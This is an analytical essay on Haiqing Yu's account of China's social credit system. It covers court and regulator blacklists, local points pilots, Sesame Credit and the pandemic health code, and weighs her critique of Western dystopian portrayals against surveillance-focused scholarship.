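# Haiqing Yu on China's social credit system and how the West portrays it

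## What the social credit system consists of

Haiqing Yu is a professor of media and communication at RMIT University in Melbourne who studies digital technology and society in China. She argues that China's social credit system is an uneven set of local practices and administrative techniques, and that Western accounts wrongly portray it as a single system of total control. Whether she is right depends partly on what the government has built and what it does to people with bad records.

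"Social credit system" is the Chinese government's collective name for policies that record, publish and reward or punish the "trustworthiness" of people, companies and public bodies. China has no national score for every citizen. The original plan did not include one either, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), a study by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that specialises in China. Foreign headlines have often conflated three separate things: blacklists kept by courts and government agencies, points schemes that some cities and counties have tried on their residents, and commercial scores such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit.

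### From bank records to a national plan

The system began with a lending problem. In the early 1990s many people and small firms in China, especially in the countryside, had no documented financial history, so banks had little basis for judging their loan applications. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, set up the country's first bank-credit registry that decade, as Yu recounts in *The social credit system as method* (2023), an essay for East Asia Forum. Officials and businesses also faced other problems that seemed related. Counterfeit goods flooded the market, and firms got stuck in "triangular debts", where A has lent to B, B to C and C to A, and none can repay until it is repaid.

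A 1999 research report proposed a "national credit management system". In 2002 "national" became "social", a change that has confused English readers ever since. *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, an article from the Australian National University's China Story project, explains that the new word meant society, and not the government alone, would build the system, and had nothing to do with grading people's social lives.

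A group of government bodies drafted the first blueprints in 2007. According to MERICS, the aim widened from about 2011, from credit rating to tackling a broad set of problems that included food scandals, pollution and corruption. This led to the Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014–2020), which the State Council, China's cabinet, published on 14 June 2014. Timo Daum, in *China's Social Credit System*, quotes its stated aim of raising "the sincerity and quality of the entire nation". The Outline called on government agencies, businesses, social organisations and individuals to become more trustworthy, but it was a plan, not a statute, and it didn't clearly define "credit". The China Story reports that when researchers asked local officials in 2019 what the system was, one asked whether the researchers could explain it.

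That vagueness let local governments attach the label to almost anything, including eating on the subway and, during the pandemic, refusing to wear a mask. Chinese legal scholars objected that the blacklists restricted citizens' rights without justification. Beijing then set limits. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that leads the system with the central bank, ordered that local points could earn rewards but not bring penalties. At the end of 2020 the central government limited blacklisting to severe violations of laws and regulations.

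### What is in force in 2026

In November 2022 the NDRC published a draft social credit law to deal with the fragmentation. It disappointed nearly everyone who wrote about it. Yu called the draft a patchwork of existing policies that put unification ahead of clarification, and The China Story said it read as if the NDRC had asked every government body for input and pasted the replies together. An NDRC action plan of June 2024 revived the goal of passing a law. In January 2026 the *Social Credit System Development Law* page on NPC Observer, a site that tracks China's legislature, still listed the law as "not yet enacted". In May, China's State Council (2026) announced the year's legislative priorities, and the headline bills concerned matters such as social assistance and childcare.

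China's social credit system has no general law of its own. Its legal basis consists of policy documents, ministry rules, and statutes on other subjects that use credit penalties for enforcement, such as the Vaccine Administration Law of 2019.

The top policy document is now the 2025 Opinions on improving the social credit system, from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Rules that cite the Opinions as their authority include the Measures on "credit repair", the procedure for clearing a bad record. The NDRC issued these Measures on 20 November 2025 with effect from 1 April 2026, as the law firm CMS notes in *Corporate reputation in China*. Chongqing's Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission reproduced the text in *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026). Under the Measures, a person or company that has corrected the violation and met its obligations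 has a right to apply for repair, unless a law or central policy rules it out. After repair, official websites stop displaying the record, the national credit platform stops passing it to other bodies, and agencies lift the penalties that went with it.

In April 2026 the NDRC and other departments also issued a national catalogue of 13 categories of information that belong in public credit files, along with a list of 14 punitive measures, GMT8 Press reported in *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026).

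The government is adding blacklists while tidying the rules for them. The market regulator's revised blacklist rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to LexisNexis's *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities with Serious Unlawful* (2026). The financial regulator followed with a trial framework, effective from October, that blacklists severe violators for three years, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026). These measures make The China Story's earlier suggestion that the system might be dying look premature, at least for blacklists. It based that suggestion partly on the authorities issuing fewer new documents on the system in 2023 than in any year since 2014.

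### Government blacklists

Each blacklist covers a particular kind of offence and has its own keeper, usually a court or a regulator. The lists are based on records of legal violations such as fraud, illegal dumping of pollutants, substandard medicine and unpaid court judgments. Regulators can enter violators by hand, and MERICS found the system as a whole to be the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring projects. Violators are listed without their consent and cannot opt out. Companies are the main target, but when a firm is listed for "severe untrustworthiness", its legal representatives and the staff directly responsible can also be punished. Some agencies also keep red lists, which reward good conduct.

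The lists get their force from joint punishment. An offender once dealt with a single agency or court. Now, under agreements between government departments, a listing by one body triggers restrictions by others, so a company with a serious violation may also lose subsidies or access to loans. The leadership promises restrictions "everywhere" in its slogan, but data sharing is poor. MERICS found that, for various sector blacklists, only 10 to 25 per cent of records reached the central social credit databases.

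The best-known list is the Supreme People's Court's list of "judgment defaulters", people and companies that have not obeyed a court order. It has run since October 2013 and works better than most because one institution manages it.

When a borrower loses a lawsuit over a loan and ignores the order to repay it, the creditor can ask the court to enforce the judgment, and the court looks for assets. GMT8 Press reported in July 2025 that the Supreme People's Court has told judges since 2024 to distinguish debtors who refuse to pay from those who are unable to. A debtor who has nothing should stay off the list. The court can give a grace period to a debtor who is willing to pay and has some prospect of doing so, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026).

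Courts list people who have money but hide it. Their names and partly masked identity numbers are published online. Courts work with airlines and railway companies, which check identity card and passport details and block listed people from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. People on the list also may not buy luxury goods or serve as company executives. MERICS reports that some public schools turned away children whose parents were on the list, a use well beyond its defined purpose.

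A debtor might try to get round the ban. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes one, surnamed Gu, from Jiangsu province, who illegally bought air and high-speed rail tickets, made 25 trips abroad and moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards. A court convicted Gu of refusing to comply with its verdict, one of 4,461 people held criminally liable for that offence in 2025.

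The restrictions last until the debtor complies with the court order. Once he has paid, the court takes his name off the list and he can book a flight again. The restrictions serve more to pressure a debtor than to leave a lasting mark on his character, though the pressure can be badly out of proportion. The China Story mentions companies that were listed over fines of just 500 yuan (about 70 US dollars), and whose executives could then neither fly nor leave the country.

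The number of people on the list is hard to establish because the court's 2026 report gives the rate of change but no total. A widely reported figure is 8.54 million in December 2023, about 1 per cent of the labour force and up from 5.7 million in early 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's 8.54 Million Credit Defaulters Hit Pandemic High Amid Household Debt Crisis*. In 2024 the courts made 2.457 million new listings, 23.4 per cent fewer than the year before, while 2.821 million came off through credit repair, according to court data republished by the brokerage platform Webull. GMT8 Press's *Supreme Court* (2025) reports another 1.033 million new entries in the first half of 2025. The Supreme People's Court reports a fall of 5.2 per cent over the whole of 2025.

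Subtraction from the 2023 figure gives about 7.8 million at the end of 2025. This estimate is rough because the figures may not all count the same thing, and The China Story gives "approximately nine million" for some point after mid-2024. A court official quoted by Cao called the decline a "positive signal". But some of the decline must come from the decision to stop listing people who have no means to pay, so it is weak evidence that debtors have become more honest.

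Older, larger figures still circulate, but they count every name added to the list since 2013, including names later removed. China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) gives 10.59 million, and Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019) gives 14.5 million. By July 2019 the list had blocked about 27.3 million plane ticket purchases and nearly 6 million train ticket purchases.

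### Local pilots

Local governments created the points schemes that made social credit famous abroad. Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, started one in 2010, and Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province, followed in 2013. After the 2014 Outline, the central government encouraged such experiments. MERICS counts 43 pilot cities, though the pilots varied widely in what they covered.

Under these schemes, some localities scored residents on conduct too minor for the courts, such as quarrelling with neighbours or letting off fireworks at forbidden times. Volunteers did the scoring, rather than artificial intelligence. Yu calls this moral side of the system *xinyong*, which she distinguishes from *zhengxin*, or financial creditworthiness. She notes that local officials saw points as a tool of moral education.

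A Rongcheng resident who breaks a traffic rule gets the ordinary fine, and the scheme then deducts points as an additional warning. Under the NDRC's 2019 order, she can lose rewards because of a low score but cannot be punished for it. The city has since made participation fully voluntary and reduced the range of behaviour it scores. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that people no longer cared about collecting points.

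Although participation is voluntary, Yu reports that employees of government agencies and public institutions, such as schools and hospitals, come under pressure to take part because it counts towards performance reviews and promotion. The NDRC's June 2024 plan still included further work on using points as incentives.

### Sesame Credit and loan records

Ordinary loan records are separate from all of this. The Credit Reference Centre of the People's Bank of China, the central bank, collects data on borrowing and repayment and supplies them to lenders, much as credit bureaus do elsewhere. Yu treats these records as part of the social credit system, on the *zhengxin* side. People who repay late have trouble getting another loan, and the remedies are also financial. In *Q&As on the Notice of the People's Bank of China on Arrangements*, the bank offered to stop displaying overdue debts of up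 to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid them in full by 31 March 2026.

Most Chinese citizens had no credit card or long borrowing history in 2015, and Ant Financial, Alibaba's finance arm, saw a business opportunity. Its Sesame Credit gave customers a three-digit score based on their shopping habits. One executive suggested that a person who bought beer might count as less trustworthy than one who bought nappies, and 5 per cent of the score came from the scores of the user's friends. This alarmed people, and the central bank also disliked it because Alibaba was at once the credit assessor, the lender, the payment service and the shop. In 2017 the bank refused Sesame Credit an official credit licence. The score still exists, in what 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?* calls "somewhat of a legal grey zone". Using it is voluntary, and according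 to The China Story it now does little of importance.

Debtors on the court's list cannot buy high-speed train tickets. Customers with low Sesame scores miss out on a company's perks, but they can still buy these tickets, as can Rongcheng residents who have lost points.

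## Yu's account of the system as a method of governing

Yu's description of social credit has changed a good deal since 2019. In that year's essay *China in a Time of Change*, she wrote that the system "uses algorithms to allocate credit scores" to individuals, businesses and institutions, and cited reports that it would go nationwide from 2020. She thought it worked mostly through "gamified obedience", in which people behaved well to earn perks such as low-interest loans or bike hire without a deposit. That account is hard to reconcile with China's lack of a national score and with its best-known blacklist, which names people who disobeyed a court.

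Other parts of the essay have held up better. Yu already described the system as an evolving project with many participants, uneven implementation and local variations, and thought it less totalitarian than the West imagined. Her later revisions mostly concern how much of the system runs on algorithms and how far it reaches into daily life.

### From scoring algorithms to a compliance tool

Yu's account has partly changed in *Living in the era of codes* (2022), her paper on China's pandemic health code. She introduces social credit there as a digital surveillance system that rates and ranks individuals, and she repeats the idea that it turns obedience into a game. A little later, without reconciling the two descriptions, she writes that no single centrally controlled system rates each Chinese person, and that social credit in practice "can be quite low-tech and de-centralised".

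Her 2023 essay for East Asia Forum separates the system's parts more clearly. Yu places the central bank's credit rating and two personal credit agencies that support it, Baihang Credit and Pudao Credit, under *zhengxin*, or financial creditworthiness. She places local attempts to govern social and moral conduct under *xinyong*. Officials in these local schemes wanted to discourage people from keeping reserved seats on public transport or neglecting elderly parents. In Hangzhou, residents who broke rubbish-sorting rules lost points on top of the formal penalty. Yu calls this side a "patchwork" of practices, through which the government also tests how much steering the public will accept. Few citizens in the pilot areas knew about the schemes or took part.

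Yu's essay misleadingly places the blacklisting of debtors under *zhengxin*, as a use of central-bank credit rating. The courts keep that list under the Supreme People's Court's own provisions (China Justice Observer, *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts*, 2018). The court sends the names to financial institutions and other bodies, according to another China Justice Observer article.

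Yu acknowledges the courts' role, noting that the penalties last until debtors comply with court orders. But her placement of the debtor list on the *zhengxin* side matters because she goes on to call that side "broadly comparable" to Western credit rating. The comparison is fair for the central bank's loan records but not for the debtor list, since Western credit bureaus don't bar people from trains for failing to repay. The blacklists of courts and regulators fit neither of her two categories well, because they punish breaches of law rather than rate borrowers or teach good behaviour.

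"Compliance", the word Yu uses in 2025, suits them better. She edited the book *Automating Governance in China?* (2025) with Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese law and governance at Leiden University. In their opening chapter, *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, they write that local governments' earlier attempts to embed social credit in everyday life "failed", often because of popular discontent and protest. They describe what remains as "predominantly limited to the financial sector and used as a compliance tool", meaning a way to make people and firms obey existing rules. Even this description understates the spread of the blacklists, which cover polluters and makers of substandard medicine as well as debtors.

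The chapter still repeats parts of the older picture. Yu and Creemers write that the system is best known for scoring, "with low-scoring individuals and corporates being placed on blacklists". People get on the court's list by disobeying a judgment, not by having a low score. Yu and Creemers also deliberately use "automation" broadly, to include systems without any sophisticated decision software, and they note that some social credit functions rely on traditional bureaucratic data entry. This lets them study social credit alongside facial recognition and shopping algorithms, but a reader can't tell from the word "automated" whether a computer decides anything.

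Changes in the system explain part of Yu's shift. Yu's 2019 essay described experiments that were still running and that many observers expected to grow. The central government ruled out penalties for low points that year, and by 2022, according to MERICS, cities had dropped their points schemes or limited them to volunteers.

### What "method" means

The unifying idea of Yu's later work is that social credit is best understood "as method". In the Asia Times version of her 2023 essay, she defines this as "a mentality of governance" that is more than a network of databases and policies. She draws on governmentality, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the ways of thinking and the techniques by which authorities govern people's conduct. Researchers who take this view focus less on what the database contains than on what officials regard as a problem, what kind of person they want to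 produce, and which tools they try.

On this reading, the Hangzhou resident who loses points for not sorting her rubbish is being told that she has fallen short as a citizen and invited to correct herself.

In Digital Asia Hub's *Interview with Haiqing Yu*, from January 2023, Yu said she wanted to make two contributions to the scholarship. The first was about how individuals and communities experienced their local schemes, including how much power they had to respond. The second was about government. She proposed treating social credit as "not a system but a set of" flexible practices and administrative techniques that vary by place within a loose central design.

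The Chinese state has long run local experiments under central direction. Yu illustrates this with two slogans, Deng Xiaoping's "crossing the river by feeling the stones" and Xi Jinping's "top-down coordination". Beijing sets a broad goal, cities try different approaches, and the central government then spreads, corrects or drops the results. The administrative structure makes uneven results likely. For example, a city's market regulator answers to both the national regulator and the city's own leaders, under an arrangement called *tiao-kuai* ("lines and blocks"). Below the city level, neighbourhood staff called grid members collect information on the residents of small areas. Yu and Creemers report that grid members and local officials are often overloaded with data entry and some fake records to meet their targets.

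Yu calls the outcome a symptom of China's "fragmented authoritarianism". Political scientists use the term for a state in which one party rules without rivals, but ministries and local governments have overlapping authority and their own interests. These bodies bargain over policy and reshape it as they carry it out. The poor data sharing between blacklists fits this description well.

Yu also thinks the vagueness is partly deliberate. Her evidence for "strategic ambiguity" is that local authorities could repurpose social credit for pandemic control without redesigning it. In 2019 she had suggested that the lack of public discussion "may be a deliberate strategy" to let people get used to the system. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, offers some support at local level. It summarises research on one city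 in which vaguely defined indicators gave officials room for discretion. Yu shows that vagueness is useful to officials, but it is much less certain that they planned it, because officials can also exploit a policy that is vague by accident. Beijing has since tried to narrow the definition with national catalogues and a draft law, which is hard to explain if it wanted the ambiguity.

Describing the system as a "method" has a more general problem. In the interview, Yu allows that the techniques may be "window dressing" or may "produce real moral-economic outcomes". Because the idea covers both possibilities, it is useful for directing researchers to what particular offices do, but it gives them very little basis for predicting what they will find. Her 2025 statement that the everyday schemes failed is more useful in this respect because evidence could show it to be false.

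### The Beijing gate

Yu illustrates lived experience most fully in the 2019 essay, with a story she says was "collected in Beijing in July 2019". She tells it in the second person. You live in a residential compound, you support the social credit system, and your good behaviour has put you on a red list, though you have no idea how the algorithms work. You sometimes criticise politics online, and censors occasionally remove your comments, but your score has not suffered.

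The management announces that the main gate will be for entry only and another gate for exit only. Cameras with facial recognition will enforce the rule, on orders from "a higher authority". The residents object because the detour will take them extra time. Talks with the management fail, so neighbours organise in a group on the messaging app WeChat and make anonymous calls to the local government. A week later the compound's security manager offers a compromise: the one-way sign will stay up, but the cameras will be switched off and everyone can use the main gate as before. The residents know the deal may not last.

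For Yu, the story shows people's agency and its limits, as well as a "flexible and responsive" authoritarianism. The story is believable as an account of bargaining, since the officials keep their sign while the residents keep their gate. The phone calls were anonymous, which suggests that at least some callers thought it unwise to give their names.

This scene is weak evidence about social credit. The dispute was over cameras and a gate. Nobody threatened to take points from the protesters or appealed against a blacklisting. The high score is part of the background, and Yu doesn't identify a scheme that could have produced it. She also doesn't say how many people she spoke to or how much of the scene comes from one informant. The case of a Rongcheng resident who contested a deduction, or a company manager who tried to get off a regulator's list, would have told readers more about how scoring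 and listing work and whether people can challenge them.

### Sorting people who cannot leave

Yu criticizes Western accounts of the system, but she doesn't defend the system itself. In the 2019 essay she imagines a Chinese internet user who cares about his privacy but can't refuse to comply with the state or the platforms. She writes that "the choice of being a hermit is a bygone memory", since people must now hand over personal information, including biometrics, to live an ordinary life.

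Yu's 2023 statement that participation in social credit is voluntary is about something different from her 2019 claim that people can't leave, though the two appear to conflict. The 2019 passage is mostly about digital life in general, where payment apps and phone companies hold people's data whether or not a city runs a points scheme. A Rongcheng resident can decline to collect points, though a teacher or hospital worker may be worse off for doing so. Someone a court has blacklisted has no such choice. Her argument that people can't leave is therefore strong for blacklists and platforms, but weak for the *xinyong* schemes that first made social credit notorious.

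In the 2025 chapter, Yu and Creemers also criticize classification itself. They borrow the sociologist David Lyon's term "social sorting" for surveillance that categorizes people in order to treat them differently. Authorities gather records, assign each person to a class and attach benefits or restrictions to that class. The sorting can look harmless because officials and companies present it as efficient or convenient.

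The Chinese state classified its citizens long before it had computers. Household registration, or *hukou*, ties people to a registered place of residence and classifies them as urban or rural. Under Mao, according to the chapter, the state used it "like a caste system" to control movement and allocate resources. Yu and Creemers see today's scoring as a continuation of that tradition, combined with a worldwide trend of applying private companies' data methods to citizens. In the city that the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions describes, rural residents faced 28 per cent of penalties and got 6 per cent of reward opportunities; for urban residents, the figures were 12 and 48 per cent. If other cities are similar, points schemes may reproduce the *hukou* divide even where their rules mention only good behaviour.

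Yu and Creemers also see a moral slant in Chinese sorting, a tendency to attribute problems such as fraud, poverty and disorder to people's morals. Following the sociologist Børge Bakken, they call this "pan-moralism". The debtor list is a good example, though not one they use. A business owner may fail to pay because he is hiding money or because his customers went bankrupt. The list's usual English name is the list of "dishonest" judgment debtors, and the top court has had to remind judges to keep people with no money off it. Both the label and the travel ban harm debtors who were merely unlucky.

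### The health code comparison

Yu's most detailed research on a system of this kind is about the health code, which local governments and technology companies introduced in February 2020 to control Covid-19. The code was a square barcode on a person's phone. Software set its colour using the person's own answers and data on where they had been, for how long and near whom. Green allowed free movement, yellow meant seven days of isolation, and red meant fourteen days of quarantine. People had to show a green code to board a bus or enter a shop, and sometimes to leave their own compound.

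Yu compares the health code with social credit on two main grounds. Both are collective names for many local systems, and both rely on what she calls "soft coercion", in which no law compels people to join but they need to take part to get services. The first point is well supported. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, a separate study of the health code, also describes independent city systems that coexisted with provincial and national ones. Travellers complained of "one person, multiple codes", and the central government ordered the local systems to share data by February 2021, but some regions were slow to obey. "Soft" seems to understate the coercion, though, since people needed the code to enter a hospital.

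She opens the paper with a story from her WeChat groups. Bad weather kept a plane from landing in Lhasa, and the crew had instructions to wait in Chengdu, then a high-risk area. A stop there would turn everyone's code yellow or red and bar them from Tibet. The captain suggested that they leave their phones off. They did, and after half an hour in Chengdu they flew to Lhasa with green codes. The story is hearsay, but unlike the Beijing gate story, it shows people dealing directly with an automated classification and getting around it.

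Older people without smartphones had fewer ways to get around the code requirement. Yu describes a bus driver who made a rural man get off because he couldn't show a code, even though he had paid his fare. In an official survey she cites, the difficulty that people who didn't use the internet named most often was being unable to enter or leave public places without a code (27.2 per cent). After a public outcry, the State Council told institutions in late 2020 to accept identity cards as well, and companies added a function that let a stranger call up another person's code. Yu credits the state with adapting, but she also writes of a "pretence of surveillance as care", in which the people the state most wanted to protect could be shut out of basic services.

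The comparison has limits. By the end of 2020, 986 million people, over 70 per cent of the population, had the health code on their phones, which Yu notes no other code or system had achieved. The code gave nearly everyone a status that software could change overnight, which social credit has never done. Yu also writes that authorities incorporated the health code into social credit during the outbreak, but the paper she cites dates from 2019, before the pandemic, so it can't support the claim. Some local governments did use the social credit label when penalising pandemic offences such as refusing to wear a mask, but that is a looser connection than incorporation.

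In June 2022, Caixin's *Did Henan Authorities Abuse Virus Controls to Stymie Swindled Bank Depositors?* reported that officials in Henan province may have broken criminal law by using the health code to stop victims of a multibillion-dollar financial scam from travelling to petition for help. The political scientist Patricia Thornton recounts that officials had changed the codes without any medical cause, and that the authorities later demoted or otherwise disciplined several of them.

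In *Local Politics in the Age of Automated Decision-Making in China*, Yu and Zeuthen (2023) treat the scandal as a local attempt to keep order that became a symbol of the abuse of power. They call the punishment of the local officials "performative". In the 2025 chapter, Yu and Creemers go further, describing those officials as scapegoats for a discriminatory system that the state had designed and promoted.

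A system as fragmented as the one Yu describes can still be abused. The Henan officials could keep fraud victims away from a protest without a national system, because they had a local database, a reason to fear the protest and nobody nearby with the power to stop them. They used the same kind of local discretion that let the Beijing residents keep their gate. Thornton likewise sees the Henan case as a sign of how much power the "zero-Covid" policy had handed to local units.

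### Her evidence and its limits

The Australian Research Council's *The Social Credit System and Everyday Life in China* (2021) records a fellowship for Yu to "empirically investigate the lived experience of social credit among individuals, families, and communities". The fellowship was worth A$1,127,500 and ran from August 2021 to August 2025. The expected results included policy briefings, reports, an open-access research hub and academic publications.

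Yu has published little fieldwork on social credit itself. The selected publications on RMIT University's *Professor Haiqing Yu* page, which run to 2023, include both health code papers but no field study of social credit. Another scholar, Haemin Jee, wrote the chapter in the 2025 book on how cities implement social credit, and Yu and Creemers refer readers to it when they say that the system is mostly confined to finance and compliance. Yu's other chapter, with Xuanzi Xu, is about price discrimination on shopping platforms. Her claims about the system's structure therefore rest largely on policy documents and other people's research, which is a reasonable basis for them, but she has much less evidence for her claims about how people live with the system.

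The health code paper has more first-hand material. Yu and two assistants in China examined twelve local codes, ten of which came from her WeChat groups of childhood friends, fellow alumni and academic colleagues. She also read tens of thousands of social media posts and drew on 25 interviews the assistants had done in Wuhan and Chengdu for a different project, on older people's digital lives. This is decent evidence on how the code's features worked and how it affected the elderly, but it can't establish what people in a points pilot think of their scores.

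Yu has acknowledged that this research is difficult. In the Digital Asia Hub interview, she said that the pandemic had left people in China more "inward-looking, self-protective and patriotic", and more suspicious of strangers. She called getting her university's ethics approval to interview people over WeChat a "big headache", and said, "I worry about the validity and quality of my data". Another researcher, Daniela Stockmann, who worked on a large face-to-face survey in China before the pandemic, says in Tech Policy Press' *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* that this type of work is no longer possible there.

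Some researchers have still been able to do smaller-scale fieldwork. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a study of a points scheme in a northern Chinese locality it calls Longshan, draws on 135 interviews and ten months of observation carried out between 2023 and 2025, largely within the term of Yu's fellowship.

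## The dystopian portrayal and Yu's objections to it

Yu developed her account partly in reply to the portrayal of China as a country that gives every citizen a score and shuts low scorers out of ordinary life. Much of the imagery comes from "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, in which people rate one another after every encounter and a woman whose average collapses becomes an outcast. Jefferson (2018), in *No, China isn't Black Mirror*, listed headlines such as "Black Mirror is coming true in China". Fortune (2019) likened the episode to the courts' list of judgment defaulters.

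The comparison with "Nosedive" fits poorly because the ratings in the episode come from friends and strangers, whereas a Chinese court blacklists debtors for disobeying a judgment. Jefferson thought the reality was more sinister than the episode because the threat comes from the state and companies rather than ordinary people.

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the other stock comparison. Nicholas Loubere and Stefan Brehm's *The Global Age of Algorithm* (2018) singles out The Economist as the most hyperbolic of the major Western outlets, for its 2016 headlines "China Invents the Digital Totalitarian State" and "China's Digital Dictatorship". In October 2018 US vice-president Mike Pence said in *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, a speech at the Hudson Institute in Washington, that by 2020 China's rulers aimed to have "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually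 every facet of human life". He called it the "social credit score", but no such system was in place by the end of 2020.

Yu writes about what "the West" imagines, but people closer to China have also compared the system to dystopian fiction. *Technological Authoritarianism in China* (Wang, 2018), an article by a political scientist in Taiwan, opens with both Orwell and *Black Mirror*. The dystopian portrayal also had some basis in fact. *Is China's social credit system really the dystopian sci-fi scenario* (Liu, 2018) recounts an announcement that a British journalist heard on the Beijing–Shanghai bullet train, warning that smoking or fare-dodging would go on a passenger's personal credit record.

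Doubts about the portrayal appeared as early as February 2017, when the website China Digital Times asked, "Black Mirror or Red Herring?" But when Americans flocked to the Chinese app RedNote in early 2025, one of their most frequent questions was whether China had a social credit score, according to *Refined social credit system boosts market environment improvement*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review.

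### One score assembled from separate systems

The imaginary national score combines the three-digit number from Alibaba's Sesame Credit, the travel ban from the courts' blacklist, the petty offences from local points schemes, and the cameras and checkpoints from Xinjiang, the western region where police keep the Uyghur minority under intense surveillance. All of these have existed somewhere in China, but no agency turns them into one number.

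In an interview published as MERICS's *The social credit system*, Rogier Creemers, later Yu's co-editor, listed sloppy reporting habits, starting with the confusion of Sesame Credit with the government's system. Reporters had some excuse, because the company and the government used such similar language that they were easy to mistake for partners in one project. Loubere and Brehm quote Lucy Peng, the chief executive of Ant Financial, promising that Sesame Credit would ensure that "the bad people in society don't have a place to go". Pence and Yu both attribute a very similar line to the government's 2014 blueprint, about making it hard for the discredited "to take a single step".

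Loubere and Brehm describe surveillance in Xinjiang that includes iris scans, compulsory spyware on phones, and a database whose algorithms grade residents as "safe", "unsafe" or somewhere in between. The authorities often send people they consider a threat to re-education centres. Loubere and Brehm say this is not social credit "per se", because the law does not allow credit files to include such data, but they think the same logic underlies both. A debtor can get off the court's list by paying, but paying doesn't help someone whom police consider unsafe. Calling both "social credit" exaggerates the credit system and makes the policing sound milder than it is.

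### The case for a "data state"

Scholars make a much stronger case for reading social credit as surveillance, though they made mistakes as well. In *Constructing a Data-Driven Society*, Liang, Das and colleagues (2020) analysed social credit as a "state surveillance infrastructure" and said it was on track to cover 1.4 billion citizens by 2020. Anne Cheung and Yongxi Chen's *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) makes a more careful argument, which doesn't depend on a national score. They define a "data state" as one that uses data to monitor, evaluate and control people comprehensively, leaving them "little room to defend their autonomy".

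The argument starts with the meaning of "credit", which by 2014 had widened from repaying loans to cover behaviour that harms the public interest. An influential Chinese theory justifies this on the grounds that people earn the authorities' trust by obeying binding rules, so any breach of law can count as a breach of trust. Some central bank officials who had helped design the original credit system questioned the theory, but the national standards incorporated it.

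Joint punishment then spreads the consequences across agencies. Even the central bank's credit reports, the most conventional part of the system, include court defaults, administrative penalties and utility payments. National policy also calls for "integrity dossiers" on students and credit records on people in certain professions. Cheung and Chen object that such files record conduct without its context and that the partly automated penalties can be disproportionate. They fear that a person's "data self" will come to dominate the "bio-self", so that officials would respond to the file and the person would have little chance to explain it.

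Cheung and Chen argue that China may become a data state if the social credit system fully integrates its financial, regulatory and moral functions and connects with other data-driven government programmes. Beijing's limits on points and blacklisting restrain the system's moral function, but its national catalogues and common rules make records easier to combine.

Weak legal protection makes the argument more persuasive. Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, finds in *社会信用体系建设的法治之道* (2019) that the penalties often violate basic legal principles, including proportionality and the rule against linking a punishment to something unrelated. Shen calls the result a crisis of legality and expects reform to be difficult because China's rule of law is immature. Yu and Creemers add that digital reforms in the courts have strengthened the party-state's authority over judges. The press offers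 some check, as Caixin's reporting on the Henan health codes showed, but it works under censorship. A person given a wrong or excessive penalty therefore has few independent institutions to turn to.

Artificial intelligence could make the system more powerful. Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, argues in the October 2026 Journal of Sichuan Normal University that social rating systems turn people's online and offline activities into scores, which officials use to assess risks and predict behaviour. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) summarises his article, citing the South China Morning Post. Lin warns that the ratings can affect people's healthcare, loans and access to government programmes, even when they don't appear to affect anyone's legal rights. He thinks that without strict rules on data, a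 tool for managing risk could become one for watching behaviour.

Lin also sees benefits, citing a platform in Anhui province that identifies low-income people who may need welfare. He agrees that the present system is fragmented, so his article is a warning about where the system could go and weak evidence that AI already runs it. Some current worries about AI surveillance concern other projects, such as the "City Brain" that Hong Kong plans to build, discussed in Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

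### Yu's objections

In her 2019 essay, Yu uses the phrase "digital dystopian narratives" to report what irritates many Chinese city dwellers and academics. In 2025, she and Creemers wrote in their own voice of "the West's imagining of dystopian authoritarianism". Neither her 2019 essay nor her 2023 one mentions *Black Mirror*, and her objections go well beyond poor comparisons to television.

In her East Asia Forum essay, Yu argues that social credit is a piecemeal collection of actions that China's leaders are trying to make smarter, not a "singular authoritarian entity". This is a decisive reply to Pence but a weaker one to Cheung and Chen, who accept that the system is fragmented and inconsistent but deny that it is "simply a patchwork". They argue that the parts are united by the state's ambition to judge people by its own standards of trustworthiness and change their behaviour through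 rewards and penalties. Yu can hardly dispute this, since she and Creemers call social credit "an evolving method of social control", which implies that it has a purpose.

The disagreement over central coordination is more substantial. Yu and Creemers complain that research focused on regime type tends to overestimate coordination and underestimate local disorder. They point out that the Communist Party has more members than Germany has citizens and governs thousands of cities and towns. A defender of the surveillance reading can cite the conference of more than forty central party and state bodies that coordinates social credit policy. Loubere and Brehm also suggest that algorithms could eventually bring local officials themselves under control, leaving a small elite in charge.

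Yu and Creemers acknowledge that Beijing hopes for something similar. The government thinks automation may reduce local officials' discretion, and therefore corruption. Yu and Creemers write that no other government "is as ambitious in automating its society". Yu's argument is stronger on the results so far, since MERICS found that most records from various sector blacklists never reached the central databases. But that finding dates from around 2021 and is a poor guide to what the databases will do in ten years.

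Yu's complaint that the dystopian reading "denies the narratives" of the people living under the system is harder to assess. Coverage that treats a whole population as victims can't explain why few residents of the pilot areas had heard of the local schemes. But the people living under the system include those on the blacklists, whose stories might well make it look worse. Yu herself lists the damage to their jobs and promotion prospects, the public shaming, and the "collateral damage to immediate family members". In a 2019 essay, which one reader commented "reads like a dystopian fantasy", she also claimed that most urban Chinese support social credit. One could reply that people whose online comments sometimes disappear have reason to keep criticism to themselves.

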